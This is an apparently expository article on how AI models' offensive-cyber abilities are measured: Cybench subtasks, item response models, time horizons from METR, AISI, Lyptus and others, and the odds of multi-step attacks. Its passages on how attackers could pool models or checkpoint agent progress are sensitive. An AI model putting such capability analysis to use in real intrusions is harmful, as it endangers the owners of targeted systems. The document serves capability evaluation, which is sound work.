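When every model fails a challenge, their scores don't show which came closest, so Cybench breaks each challenge into subtasks, which are questions whose answers a program can check. For the MOTP login puzzle, the agent must first name the file that contains the account details, then the file with the password bug, and so on until it submits the flag. It gets up to five turns and one answer for each question.

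Zhang and colleagues report three figures: the share of flags captured without the questions, the share captured with them, and the average share of subtasks answered correctly. Each puts a different model first:

| Model | Flags, unaided | Flags, with questions | Subtasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |

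The changes of leader mean little by themselves, because with 40 challenges and one attempt at each, a single flag is worth 2.5 points. Larger differences are more informative. o1-preview captured only slightly more flags than the weakest models, but it answered nearly half of the subtasks, while Llama 3 70B answered 8%. Partial credit shows that o1-preview understood parts of many challenges it couldn't finish.

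This result does not show that o1-preview would have got halfway without the questions, because they tell an agent what to look for and in what order, which is often a large part of the problem. Every question within a challenge also has equal weight, so naming a file counts as much as working out how to get past the password check.

Partial scores should also be compared with the score for doing nothing. In SecProbe, a program grades each repair from 0 to 100, but unrepaired software already gets 44.5 on average, partly because its ordinary functions work. The weakest agent's average of about 51 is therefore very little progress. Kimi K3 had the highest average score, about 76, while GLM-5.3 had the highest pass rate, completing 28% of repairs. For someone who wants secure software, the pass rate matters more, since one remaining vulnerability may be enough for an attacker. In an attack,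 partial progress can be useful if a skilled person finishes the job, but it is of little use if the agent is working alone.

### Item response models

Exam boards have long had to compare candidates who answered questions of different difficulty. Many use item response models, which estimate the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question from the same set of answers. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability that an agent with ability θ solves a challenge with difficulty b is

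p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

An agent whose ability equals a challenge's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if the agent's ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher. A program looks for the abilities and difficulties that best explain the recorded results. Difficulty here means difficulty for the agents tested, so nobody has to label the challenges as easy or hard first.

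*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath et al., 2026) fitted this model to results from 250 tasks in which an agent has to find and repair planted weaknesses in real open-source software. Eleven agents each attempted every task four times, and their estimated abilities fell into three groups. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted success rate is 77% for the top group (Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra), 61% for the middle group and 42% for the bottom group.

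These figures are enough to predict results on other tasks. A 77% chance means that the top group's ability is about 1.2 units above the median difficulty, since e^−1.2 is 0.30 and 1/1.30 is 77%. By the same calculation, the middle group is about 0.45 units above it and the bottom group 0.3 units below. On a task two units harder than the median, the top group is 0.8 units short, which gives it a 31% chance of success. The middle group's chance is about 17% and the bottom group's is 9%. An evaluator could check the model by comparing such predictions with results on tasks that were not used to fit it.

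The fit also estimates that 66 of the 250 tasks (uncertainty range 48 to 78) leave room for improvement, because even the strongest agent has a predicted chance below 50% of solving each one. Every agent failed on 20 of the tasks. The exact difficulty of these 20 is uncertain, because total failure shows that a task is very hard for these agents but not how hard.

The Rasch model ranks agents in the same order as the plain average when every agent attempts every task equally often, as Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out for their own data. It would therefore not settle the invented case of models A and B, because, like the average, it would put A first on the test with 80 easy challenges and B first on the balanced one.

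Knowing how difficult each challenge is helps when agents have attempted different challenges, because an evaluator can still put the agents on one scale, much as an exam board can compare candidates who sat different papers. The evaluator can also choose the most informative challenges, which are those the agent is equally likely to pass or fail. In the Rasch model, the information in one attempt is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so a challenge with a 95% chance of success provides only about a fifth as much information as one with a 50% chance. Luo and colleagues used this idea to test models that had played no part in building SecProbe. They needed 140 tasks to reach a given precision when they selected each task using earlier results, compared with 181 when they selected tasks at random.

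SecProbe uses a slightly richer model, in which each task also has a discrimination α:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−α(θ − b))

A high α means that the task separates strong agents from weak ones sharply. For example, if α is 2, an agent whose ability is half a unit above the task's difficulty has a 73% chance of solving it, and an agent half a unit below has a 27% chance. If α is 0.5, the chances are 56% and 44%, so success is much weaker evidence of who is stronger. In effect, this model is a weighted average with weights that come from the data. Tasks count most when generally strong agents solve them and generally weak ones fail. This reduces the influence of faulty tasks, but it also gives less weight to a task that needs a rare skill which an otherwise mediocre agent happens to have, even though a security evaluator might care about that skill.

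Luo and colleagues' ranking of agents, each a combination of a language model and a scaffold, hardly depends on the choice of statistical model. When they used the simpler Rasch model, the ranking was nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.96 (1 would be identical). A more complex model, which lets each agent be better or worse at particular programming languages and types of weakness, gave a correlation of 0.98. The choice of the next 20 tasks was also fairly stable, with 16 unchanged under the Rasch model and 18 under the more complex one.

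All of this evidence comes from repairing code, so CWE-bench and SecProbe do not show that a single scale fits attacks equally well. The Stanford AIMS Lab notes that the estimated ability partly reflects the scaffold, not only the language model. In CWE-bench, Claude Opus 5.5 ran in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex, and the fit cannot separate the effects of the models from those of the coding tools.

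### Luck in the attempts and luck in the choice of challenges

Two hypothetical agents could both have a 50% success rate on eight challenges, one by always solving the same four and the other by solving each of the eight half of the time. If an evaluator repeats the test with the same challenges, the consistent agent will score 50% again, while the erratic one's score will vary, with a standard error of about 8 points for five attempts per challenge. With eight new challenges of the same kind, the consistent agent's score becomes the less predictable one, with a standard error of about 18 points, because its score depends on how many of the new challenges it can solve.

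*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) is a report from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that CAISI belongs to. Its method is based on the distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, explains that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Claims about real attacks require at least generalized accuracy, because no attacker will face the exact questions in the test.

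To separate the two kinds of luck, Keller and colleagues use a hierarchical model similar to the Rasch model, except that it treats the difficulties as draws from a common distribution and estimates how widely they vary. They applied it to 22 language models on three general benchmarks. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning tasks, so an ordinary results table would show no difference between the sets. But NIST reports that the models were more consistent from one attempt to the next on questions about small tables of data than on questions about logical validity, while their performance varied more from one table question to another. Repeating a challenge helps when a model's results vary between attempts, but if they are consistent, only adding challenges helps. An evaluator with an expert tier of 8 or 21 challenges will often gain more from writing new ones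 than from a sixth attempt at each.

When AISI estimates the length of tasks that models can complete, it accounts for luck in both the choice of tasks and the outcomes of attempts. It recomputes the estimate 1,000 times, each time with a random selection of tasks and of attempts at those tasks, and reports how much the estimates vary.

Luettgau and colleagues also use hierarchical models to improve estimates based on few results. Agent tests are expensive, and an evaluator may have fewer than 20 results for some group of tasks. The model assumes that a system's scores in different groups are similar, so it moves the estimate for a group with few results towards the overall average, a method called partial pooling. This makes a few lucky successes less likely to be mistaken for a special talent. Partial pooling would be misleading if someone applied it to difficulty tiers without including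 in the model which tier was harder, because success on apprentice tasks would then raise the estimate for expert ones.

The method still involves a choice of weights. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it puts overall performance midway between the coding and reasoning scores, which Luettgau and colleagues say is what one would intuitively expect. That is a sensible default, but it treats coding and reasoning as equally important. Their rule for declaring two models equivalent is riskier. It requires only that the narrower uncertainty interval lie entirely inside the wider one, and an interval based on only a few attempts can be wide enough to contain almost any other.

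### Is one ability scale enough?

Hardy (2026) points out that reporting one score per benchmark assumes that the benchmark measures a single ability. The item response formulas make this assumption testable because both give the agent with the higher ability a better chance on every challenge. Discrimination changes the size of this advantage but never reverses it. The invented models A and B break this rule, since A does better on easy challenges and B does better on hard ones. If real models showed the same pattern over many attempts, no pair of positions on a single scale could describe their results.

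CWE-bench offers some evidence of such reversals. Its tasks fall into ten classes of weakness, and each of the four leading agents comes first in at least one. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude that a benchmark covering only a few classes could rank agents differently, and they want separate results for each class. Their advice is sound, but the differences in which agent leads are weak support for it. The four agents' overall scores are within three points of one another, and each class contains only 17 to 40 tasks. Luck alone could move an agent's score in one class by 7 to 11 points, so different agents would often lead in different classes even if all four were equally good at everything.

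The agents also differed in which tasks they solved. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never did, and GPT-6 Astra repaired 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Some of this difference is luck, since an agent with a 30% chance of success per attempt fails four times in a row about a quarter of the time. Together, the top three agents solved 226 tasks, compared with 198 for the best one alone, but they also had three times as many attempts. An attacker with access to several models could combine them in the same way, and no single model's average would show how much that helps.

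In SecProbe, the overall order of the agents remains stable when the statistical model allows for special strengths. But an agent in the middle of that order could still be the best at one type of weakness, so the stable rankings don't settle the question.

A single scale fails most clearly when it includes people as well as models. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* is an attempt to place humans and language models together using general AI benchmarks. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single index can't reproduce both patterns, so the project estimates four separate skills.

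In hacking tests, first solve times and expertise tiers are both based on people, and what is difficult for people may not be difficult for models. In 2024, human solve times closely matched the limits of what models could solve, but they may match less well for models whose strengths differ more from those of a human contestant. NIST found that question writers' difficulty ratings for graduate-level science questions were only weakly related to how difficult they were for 22 language models. If evaluators publish results for every challenge, as Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did for 100 of their tasks, readers can apply their own weights and see whether the ranking changes.

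## What does a cyber time horizon measure?

A time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in human working time. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert an hour, though the model itself may finish in minutes.

Success rates are awkward for tracking progress because they can't exceed 100%. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the average success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. That increase doesn't show how much longer or harder the tasks models can complete have become. A time horizon expresses progress as a task length in minutes or hours, and it can keep rising as long as evaluators have long enough tasks.

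METR, a research non-profit, developed the measure for software work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on three sets of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. These figures don't carry over to other kinds of work, so hacking needs its own measurements. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to nine existing benchmarks and found horizons of only seconds to minutes in some domains.

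### From human times to a horizon

The evaluator first times human experts on each task, or estimates how long they would need. The model then attempts all the tasks. METR ran each model about eight times on each one, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Finally, the evaluator fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. If t is the human time, the curve is

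p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Each model has its own fitted values of h and β. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

This is an item response model that measures a task's difficulty by the logarithm of the time it takes humans, instead of estimating it from the AI models' results. The slope varies by AI model instead of by task.

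The horizon for any other success rate follows from the same curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives it as

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the term in the first bracket is 1/4. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1. Its 80% horizon is then a quarter as long, or 15 minutes, and it has a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task. A horizon is therefore not the longest task a model can complete, although Epoch AI introduces it in roughly those words.

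With a slope of 2, the 80% horizon would be 30 minutes, and with a slope of 0.5 it would be under 4 minutes. The ranking of two models can therefore depend on the success rate used. A model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.5 leads at 50% over a model with a horizon of 40 minutes and a slope of 2. At 80%, the second model leads, with a horizon of 20 minutes compared with under 4, and it is far more reliable on short tasks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet of about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%, which imply a slope of about 1.4.

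The 80% figure depends more on the shape of the curve, and it averages over tasks that may differ a lot. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* uses a model that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and finds that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. This criticism concerns the software estimates, but it could also apply to the cyber studies that borrow the method.

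### Two early estimates, ten times apart

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) was an early attempt to apply the method to hacking. Peters, a software engineer who worked alone and paid for the model runs, combined 552 tasks from five datasets. The tasks range in length from terminal commands that an expert types in about a second to the hardest Cybench challenges. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and the trend since 2019 implied that the horizon doubled about every five months.

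Most of the human times behind these figures are Peters's estimates, because only Cybench came with recorded times. Peters made most of these estimates with help from an AI model, and relied on that help most for the long and complex tasks. Each model attempted each task once, with at most 15 or 25 tool calls on the capture-the-flag challenges. The small model o4-mini did slightly better than o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Peters thinks was probably luck.

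The six-minute horizon is about a tenth of the software horizon Peters used for comparison. Hacking may be harder for models, since one wrong step can ruin an exploit without producing a useful error message. But Cybench's recorded times are those of the fastest teams, and Peters used them as a reference for estimating how long other challenges take. In reply to a reader, Peters agreed that using the fastest teams' times could explain much of the gap.

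If the people who set the recorded times were so fast that every time was a fifth of what an ordinary professional needs (an invented figure), the true horizon would be 30 minutes instead of six. The doubling time would not change, because every model's horizon would be off by the same factor. An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would also distort the doubling time. Peters's estimates could easily contain such an error, because the help from AI increased with the length of the task.

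In the same year, Palisade Research took its human times from a live contest. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two March 2025 competitions that Palisade opened to AI teams. In the first, four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges, which left too few failures to calculate a horizon. The second, Cyber Apocalypse, had 62 challenges and more than 8,000 human teams. The best agent solved 20 challenges and finished in the top 10%.

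Hack The Box, the contest's organiser, measures how long a participant takes from first opening a challenge to submitting the flag. The 50% horizon based on these times was about one hour. Petrov and Volkov describe this as an hour for the median participant, but the graph they cite uses the top 1% of human teams. The hour may therefore be a typical time among very strong teams, which would make the result more impressive.

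The horizon stayed within a similar order of magnitude when it was recalculated for different choices of which teams count as experts. This supports the rough size of the horizon, but it leaves uncertainty about when models reach a given horizon. If the horizon doubles every six months, a factor of two or three between definitions of "expert" equals six to ten months of progress. Contest times also exist only for teams that solve a challenge, so the times for the hardest challenges come only from people good enough to finish.

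Palisade's estimate is ten times as long as Peters's, even though the contest took place about three months before the newest model in Peters's study came out. The team behind the contest's best agent had spent about 500 hours developing its scaffold, whereas Peters used a standard scaffold with a tight limit on tool calls. The two estimates can't show how much of the gap comes from differences between the agents and how much from differences in the human times.

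### Professional timers and larger budgets

Peters later founded Lyptus Research, a small group in Sydney, and extended the study with Jack Payne. Before starting the extension, Peters pointed out that the first version had another weakness because all of its longer tasks were contest puzzles. The new study added two benchmarks built on real vulnerabilities in real software. It was published in April 2026, according to Lyptus Research's *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*.

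The study used 291 tasks, and ten offensive-security professionals calibrated the time estimates. Lyptus Research's recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered paid work on tasks matched to each person's skills. Specialists finish such tasks faster than a general security professional would, so matching shortens the horizons. The specialists' calibrated estimates are still a much firmer basis for the horizons than a software engineer's estimates.

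*Import AI 452*, a newsletter on AI research (Clark, 2026), quotes the main results. The 50% horizon was 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex. The horizon doubled every 9.8 months for the best models since 2019 and every 5.7 months for those since 2024. Both of the newest models were above both trend lines.

Those horizons apply to a budget of two million tokens. With ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That is about 1.8 doublings, or about as much as ten months of new models would add at the study's recent rate.

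A later Lyptus estimate shows even more clearly why a horizon needs a stated token budget. *Takeaways from the Australian AI Safety Forum*, an attendee's account of a July 2026 event, reports that GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 5.1 hours with two million tokens, less than half that of the older GPT-5.3 Codex with ten million. Comparing the two horizons without their budgets would make the newer model look much worse.

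GPT-5.5 solved 80.7% of the tasks with a budget of two million tokens. Lyptus then let it retry the failed tasks with up to 50 million tokens. It solved about three fifths of them, which raised the total to 92.4% and pushed the fitted horizon past 12 hours, the limit of what the dataset can reliably measure. The model would probably have solved some of those tasks on a second try at the original budget, so the gain is not all due to the extra tokens. Lyptus would have to retry the same failures with two million tokens to separate the two effects.

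Joel Becker of METR, who helped to fund Lyptus and is one of Kwa's co-authors, called Lyptus's time estimates reasonable and said its work compares favourably with AISI's. But his best guess was that the most recent models would saturate all of Lyptus's tasks. Peters agreed that they certainly would at higher budgets.

### Why AISI's measure reached its limit

AISI estimates horizons from its suite of narrow tasks. Human experts have timed over a third of them, and experts estimated the times for the rest. AISI focuses on the 80% horizon and limits every attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon was 16 minutes, which AISI says applies only to its own testing set-up and to tasks similar to those in the suite.

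In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which is almost sixfold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

AISI could not say by how much, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 hardly ever failed the six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview did slightly better than GPT-5.5, solving all six on every attempt within the token limit. To locate an 80% horizon, an evaluator needs tasks on which the model starts to fail, because the curve crosses 80% only if success falls as tasks get longer.

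A model's time horizon is hard to estimate from a near-perfect record. If a hypothetical model succeeds 97% of the time on 12-hour tasks and the slope is 1, its 80% horizon is 97 hours. If it succeeds 99% of the time, the horizon is 297 hours. An evaluator would need hundreds of attempts on many such tasks to tell 97% from 99%. The slope matters just as much, since a slope of 2 would reduce the 97 hours to 34. No task in the suite is long enough to show which slope is right, so AISI reports very wide upper error bars for the two models.

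Writing more long tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. Peters says a typical engagement with two professional attackers costs around $30,000 a week. If that covers 80 hours of work, one person's attempt at a 12-hour task would cost about $4,500, and the evaluator needs several people per task. AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, so the top of its scale has the fewest tasks and the least certain times.

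Without the token limit, models succeed too often for AISI to compute horizons. But under a tight limit, a model can improve its horizon by using fewer tokens on tasks it could already solve, and a model that makes good use of a large budget gets no credit for that. AISI accepts this in order to compare models over time, and says the result understates what the newest models can do. An attacker who can afford more tokens would not be bound by the limit.

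The four studies differ in nearly every design choice that affects the length of a horizon:

| Study | Source of human times | Success rate | Limit per attempt | Longest horizon reported | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | Mostly AI-assisted estimates | 50% | 15 or 25 tool calls on CTFs | 6 minutes | About 5 months since 2019 |
| Petrov and Volkov | Contest teams | 50% | Set by each AI team | About 1 hour | Not estimated |
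| Lyptus Research, April 2026 | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | 50% | 2 million tokens, or 10 million | 3.2 hours, or 10.5 hours | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| AISI | Timed experts for over a third, estimates for the rest | 80% | 2.5 million tokens | Too long to measure reliably | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

### How firm are the doubling times?

Doubling times are easier to compare between studies than horizons are, because a constant error in the human times cancels out. Recent estimates agree fairly well. Lyptus found 5.7 months and AISI 4.7, and AISI calculates from METR's data that the 80% horizon on software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. AISI's estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

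The agreement is weaker over longer periods. Peters's and Lyptus's trends both start with GPT-2 in 2019, but Peters's doubling time is about five months and Lyptus's is 9.8, probably because they start from different horizons. If the horizon was six minutes in June 2025 and had doubled every five months, GPT-2's horizon in November 2019 would have been about three hundredths of a second. No task in Peters's study is anywhere near that short, so the early part of Peters's trend is an extrapolation. Lyptus puts GPT-2's horizon at 30 seconds, and reaching three hours from there takes far fewer doublings. Estimates that start in 2024 avoid this problem because the models' horizons fall within the range of the tasks.

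Even then, two doublings of a time horizon may not represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 of METR's tasks, without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rises at a nearly constant rate on the logarithmic scale outside that range. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

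Nobody has shown that cyber tasks follow the same pattern. If they do, part of the rapid growth in 2025 required little improvement in the models, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon in AISI's suite is inside the flat stretch, where difficulty rises little with human time. The growth since then would be more impressive, because the newest models have passed 30 minutes and their horizons have kept growing as fast. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing plots of how difficulty varies with human time alongside the horizons, which would help the cyber studies as much as METR's.

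Projecting these trends forward is riskier. Peters calculated in 2025 that a six-minute horizon could reach a week in a little over five years. AISI says that its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a law, and that it is unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. More results from the same suite can't settle this, because any better model would also score at the top of the scale.

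### A twelve-hour puzzle and a twelve-hour intrusion

A model that can solve puzzles that take an expert 12 hours can't necessarily carry out an intrusion that takes an expert just as long, because the two tasks require different abilities. The expert solving a puzzle spends that time working out one difficult thing, such as how an unfamiliar program handles its memory. An intruder might spend 12 hours on dozens of easier jobs across several machines, while deciding what to try next and avoiding detection.

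The tasks in these studies also leave out much of what makes an intrusion difficult. According to the account of the July forum, Lyptus's tasks are bounded, have checkable answers, and run against undefended targets. AISI notes that its narrow suite covers only some of the abilities that matter in real attacks. METR's software tasks can likewise all be scored automatically, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding success, works best on such tasks. Models may therefore do better on them than on equally long work where success is harder to define.

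Peters, whose own studies found the rapid growth, thinks people can overstate current models' abilities. Peters says a full test attack against even a moderately capable team of defenders is "a very different proposition to isolated benchmark tasks." Peters would like to hire professional attackers to break into consenting companies, have AI agents do the same, and compare the results.

A time horizon can also understate how useful a model is to an attacker. Many useful parts of an attack take an expert only minutes, and a model with a short horizon could still do thousands of them. For an attacker who needs an exploit for one known weakness, the relevant figures are the model's success rate and cost on that kind of task, and it may not matter whether the model could manage a whole day's work.

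AISI's July 2026 comparison of open and closed models shows roughly how much the type of task matters. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, performed about as well on the narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On AISI's simulated networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI therefore puts it four to seven months behind the best closed models. The three-month difference between the two results is small, and matching a model to the nearest earlier release is a coarse method. Still, the difference is what one would expect if models become able to do separate tasks before they can combine them.

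## Can the chance of a whole attack be calculated from its steps?

The chance of completing a whole attack can't be calculated from step success rates alone, because it also depends on whether the agent can retry failed steps. Suppose an agent succeeds at each step of a hypothetical 32-step attack 90% of the time. If the steps are independent and one failure ends the attack, the agent has about a 3% chance of completing it (0.9 to the 32nd power). If the agent can try each step up to three times without losing progress, its chance of passing each step rises to 99.9%, and its chance of completing the attack rises to about 97%.

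Small errors in the step scores can greatly change the result too. Without retries, a 32-step attack would have a 19% chance of success if the success rate per step were 95%, and about 0.6% if it were 85%. Random errors partly cancel out across the steps, but errors that affect every step don't, for example if all the test versions are slightly easier than the real thing. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, point out that because of this arithmetic, models can seem to suddenly become able to complete long tasks when they have only become slightly more reliable at each step.

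The step scores can't be worked out from the result for a whole attack either. In AISI's tests, a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. A 60% completion rate would fit a 98.4% chance of success at each step with no retries, or a 75% chance with up to three tries at each step.

### Steps that depend on one another

Multiplication doesn't require the steps to be independent. The chance of completing a sequence always equals the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second given success at the first, and so on:

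P(all steps) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

An evaluator assumes that the steps are independent when they replace these conditional probabilities with success rates from separate challenges. Those rates can be far from the conditional probabilities if the steps share a cause of failure. Suppose an agent understands the target's operating system in 90% of attacks and then succeeds at every step, but fails at every step in the other 10%. Its success rate on each step is 90%, and multiplying those rates over a 32-step attack gives about a 3% chance of completing it, but the agent completes the attack 90% of the time.

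Dependence can also make an attack less likely to succeed than the separate scores suggest, because a poor solution to one step may make the next step harder. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they must put tasks in sequence or fix errors they caused. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk, but such failures would make single-task scores overestimate the chance of completing an attack.

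*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack by multiplying conditional probabilities. It divides each attack into tactics, which are broad goals listed in the public catalogue MITRE ATT&CK, such as gaining access or moving between machines. Each probability is an attacker's chance of succeeding at a tactic, given success at the previous one and given the hardest benchmark task that the attacker's AI model can solve. Nine human experts estimated these probabilities for one kind of attack. For the other eight, the estimates came from a language model answering in the role of various experts.

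Taking the benchmark result into account captures some of the dependence between steps, since a more capable model is more likely to succeed at all of them. The method still simplifies a lot. It assumes that each tactic either succeeds or fails and that the attacker must succeed at every one. If an attacker uses a tactic several times, the experts give a single probability for all the uses. Of the earlier tactics, each probability takes into account only the one just before, which is exact only if a tactic can't succeed unless all the earlier ones have.

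Errors in such estimates compound. In a model with ten steps, overestimating each probability by a tenth makes the final figure 2.6 times the correct one. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet. They publish the numbers so that experts can identify which estimates they disagree about.

### What a failure erases

An agent that fails at step 20 might have to start again from step 1, or it might be able to retry step 20. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calls these cases full reset and full retention. Between these extremes, an agent may have checkpoints, so that a failure erases only the progress since the last one.

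For a stretch of n steps that restarts from its beginning after any failure, with success probability p at each step, the average number of step attempts needed to get through is

(1 − pⁿ) / ((1 − p) × pⁿ)

The table applies this formula to an invented 32-step attack, for an agent that keeps trying until it finishes:

| What a failure erases | Average attempts at 90% per step | Average attempts at 50% per step |
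|---|---|---|
| All progress | 281 | 8.6 billion |
| Progress since the last checkpoint, with one every 8 steps | 53 | 2,040 |
| No progress | 36 | 64 |

Whether an agent has to start again after a failure matters far more when the steps are hard. If each step has a 50% chance of success, an agent that always starts again would never finish in practice, while one that keeps its progress needs 64 attempts on average.

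Real attackers keep some of their progress. A password that worked yesterday may still work today, and an attacker who has mapped a network still has the map after an exploit fails. One agent's failed attempt can also help the next agent. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model saving time and money by using what a different model had already done to a target.

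An attacker can also build agents that save their progress deliberately. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes agents that operate ordinary computer programs, and divides their long tasks into intermediate goals. When an agent reaches one, the system saves a copy of its workspace, along with notes on what the agent has found and still has to do. Later attempts can start from that copy. An attacker could do the same with the agent's own machine and notes, but couldn't restore the target's network to an earlier state, so a crashed server or alerted defenders could still affect later attempts.

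Most tests start each attempt from a fresh copy of the environment, so their success rates apply best to an attacker who gets no lasting benefit from a failed attempt.

### Other routes to the same goal

A fixed list of steps leaves out other ways an attacker could succeed. If an agent can try two independent routes into a system, each with a 30% chance of working, it has a 51% chance of getting in. If it has time for only one, its chance stays at 30%. Two routes that depend on the same missing skill may be no better than one. Murray and colleagues account for these differences by specifying whether an attacker needs all the methods for a tactic, can try each of them, or has to choose one. They make this distinction only where they expect it to matter, because every extra branch requires more estimates.

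### Stage results from complete runs

Evaluators can measure conditional probabilities by recording how far each complete run gets. An early example is *AUTOPENBENCH* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024), which has 33 vulnerable machines. Of these, 22 are teaching exercises and 11 contain publicly known flaws from real software. The benchmark breaks each attack into milestones, such as identifying the target, logging in and gaining full control. A run's progress rate is the share of milestones it reached. A language model checks the agent's log for each milestone, and people can correct its mistakes.

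The agent, which used GPT-4o, captured the flag on 7 of the 33 machines, or 21%. In its failed runs, it reached 39% of the milestones on average. Like Cybench's subtask scores, this progress rate weights every part equally, so it can overstate how close the agent came to success. On the five machines with faulty access controls, the agent always logged in, which alone accounted for at least 40% of the milestones, but it gained full control of only one machine.

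In the tests on 11 machines with real flaws, the agent found the machine on the network every time and identified the vulnerable application in 55% of cases. It chose the right exploit in 83% of those cases, and when it had chosen the right one, it set it up correctly 60% of the time. These percentages match 11, 6, 5 and 3 machines. The agent completed only one of the 11 tasks.

Multiplying the conditional rates gives exactly 1 in 11, because they come from the same runs as the final result. The product is therefore no better at predicting the chance of a whole attack than a count of complete successes. The rates are useful for showing where the agent gets stuck, but even that becomes uncertain in the later stages. For example, the 60% is 3 successes out of 5, which has a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 95%.

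In a second version, a person gave the agent its goals one at a time and could adapt them to its reports and point out mistakes. This version completed 21 of the 33 tasks, so the underlying model could evidently do many steps that the autonomous agent had never reached. But the person did more than put the steps in order, so the comparison doesn't isolate the difficulty of planning.

Later AutoPenBench results show only modest progress among specialised systems with weaker models. *Pentest-R1* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model specifically for attacks and reports a success rate of 24.2%, compared with 21.2% for GPT-4o, a difference of one machine. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* found that some systems score above 70% on purpose-built benchmarks but below 30% on shared ones such as AutoPenBench. Neither source tests the strongest models of late 2026.

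Evaluators still use milestones for longer attacks. AISI groups the steps of its 32-step simulated attack into nine milestones to measure partial progress, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

### Starting from a prepared state

Complete runs provide little evidence about late steps if most runs fail early. Evaluators can get more evidence by starting an agent in the situation it would face after the early steps. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) did this for 12 vulnerable web systems. Three experts broke into each system independently, and a panel of five checked and merged their solutions. In each stage test, a model receives the experts' output from the previous stage and has to do only the next one.

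GPT-4o scored 0.39 for finding possible weaknesses, 0.65 for discarding those that didn't apply, 0.27 for deciding which to exploit next and 0.27 for writing a working exploit. The product is under 2%. But when Yang and colleagues connected the stages into a complete attack, also using GPT-4o, 31% of runs succeeded.

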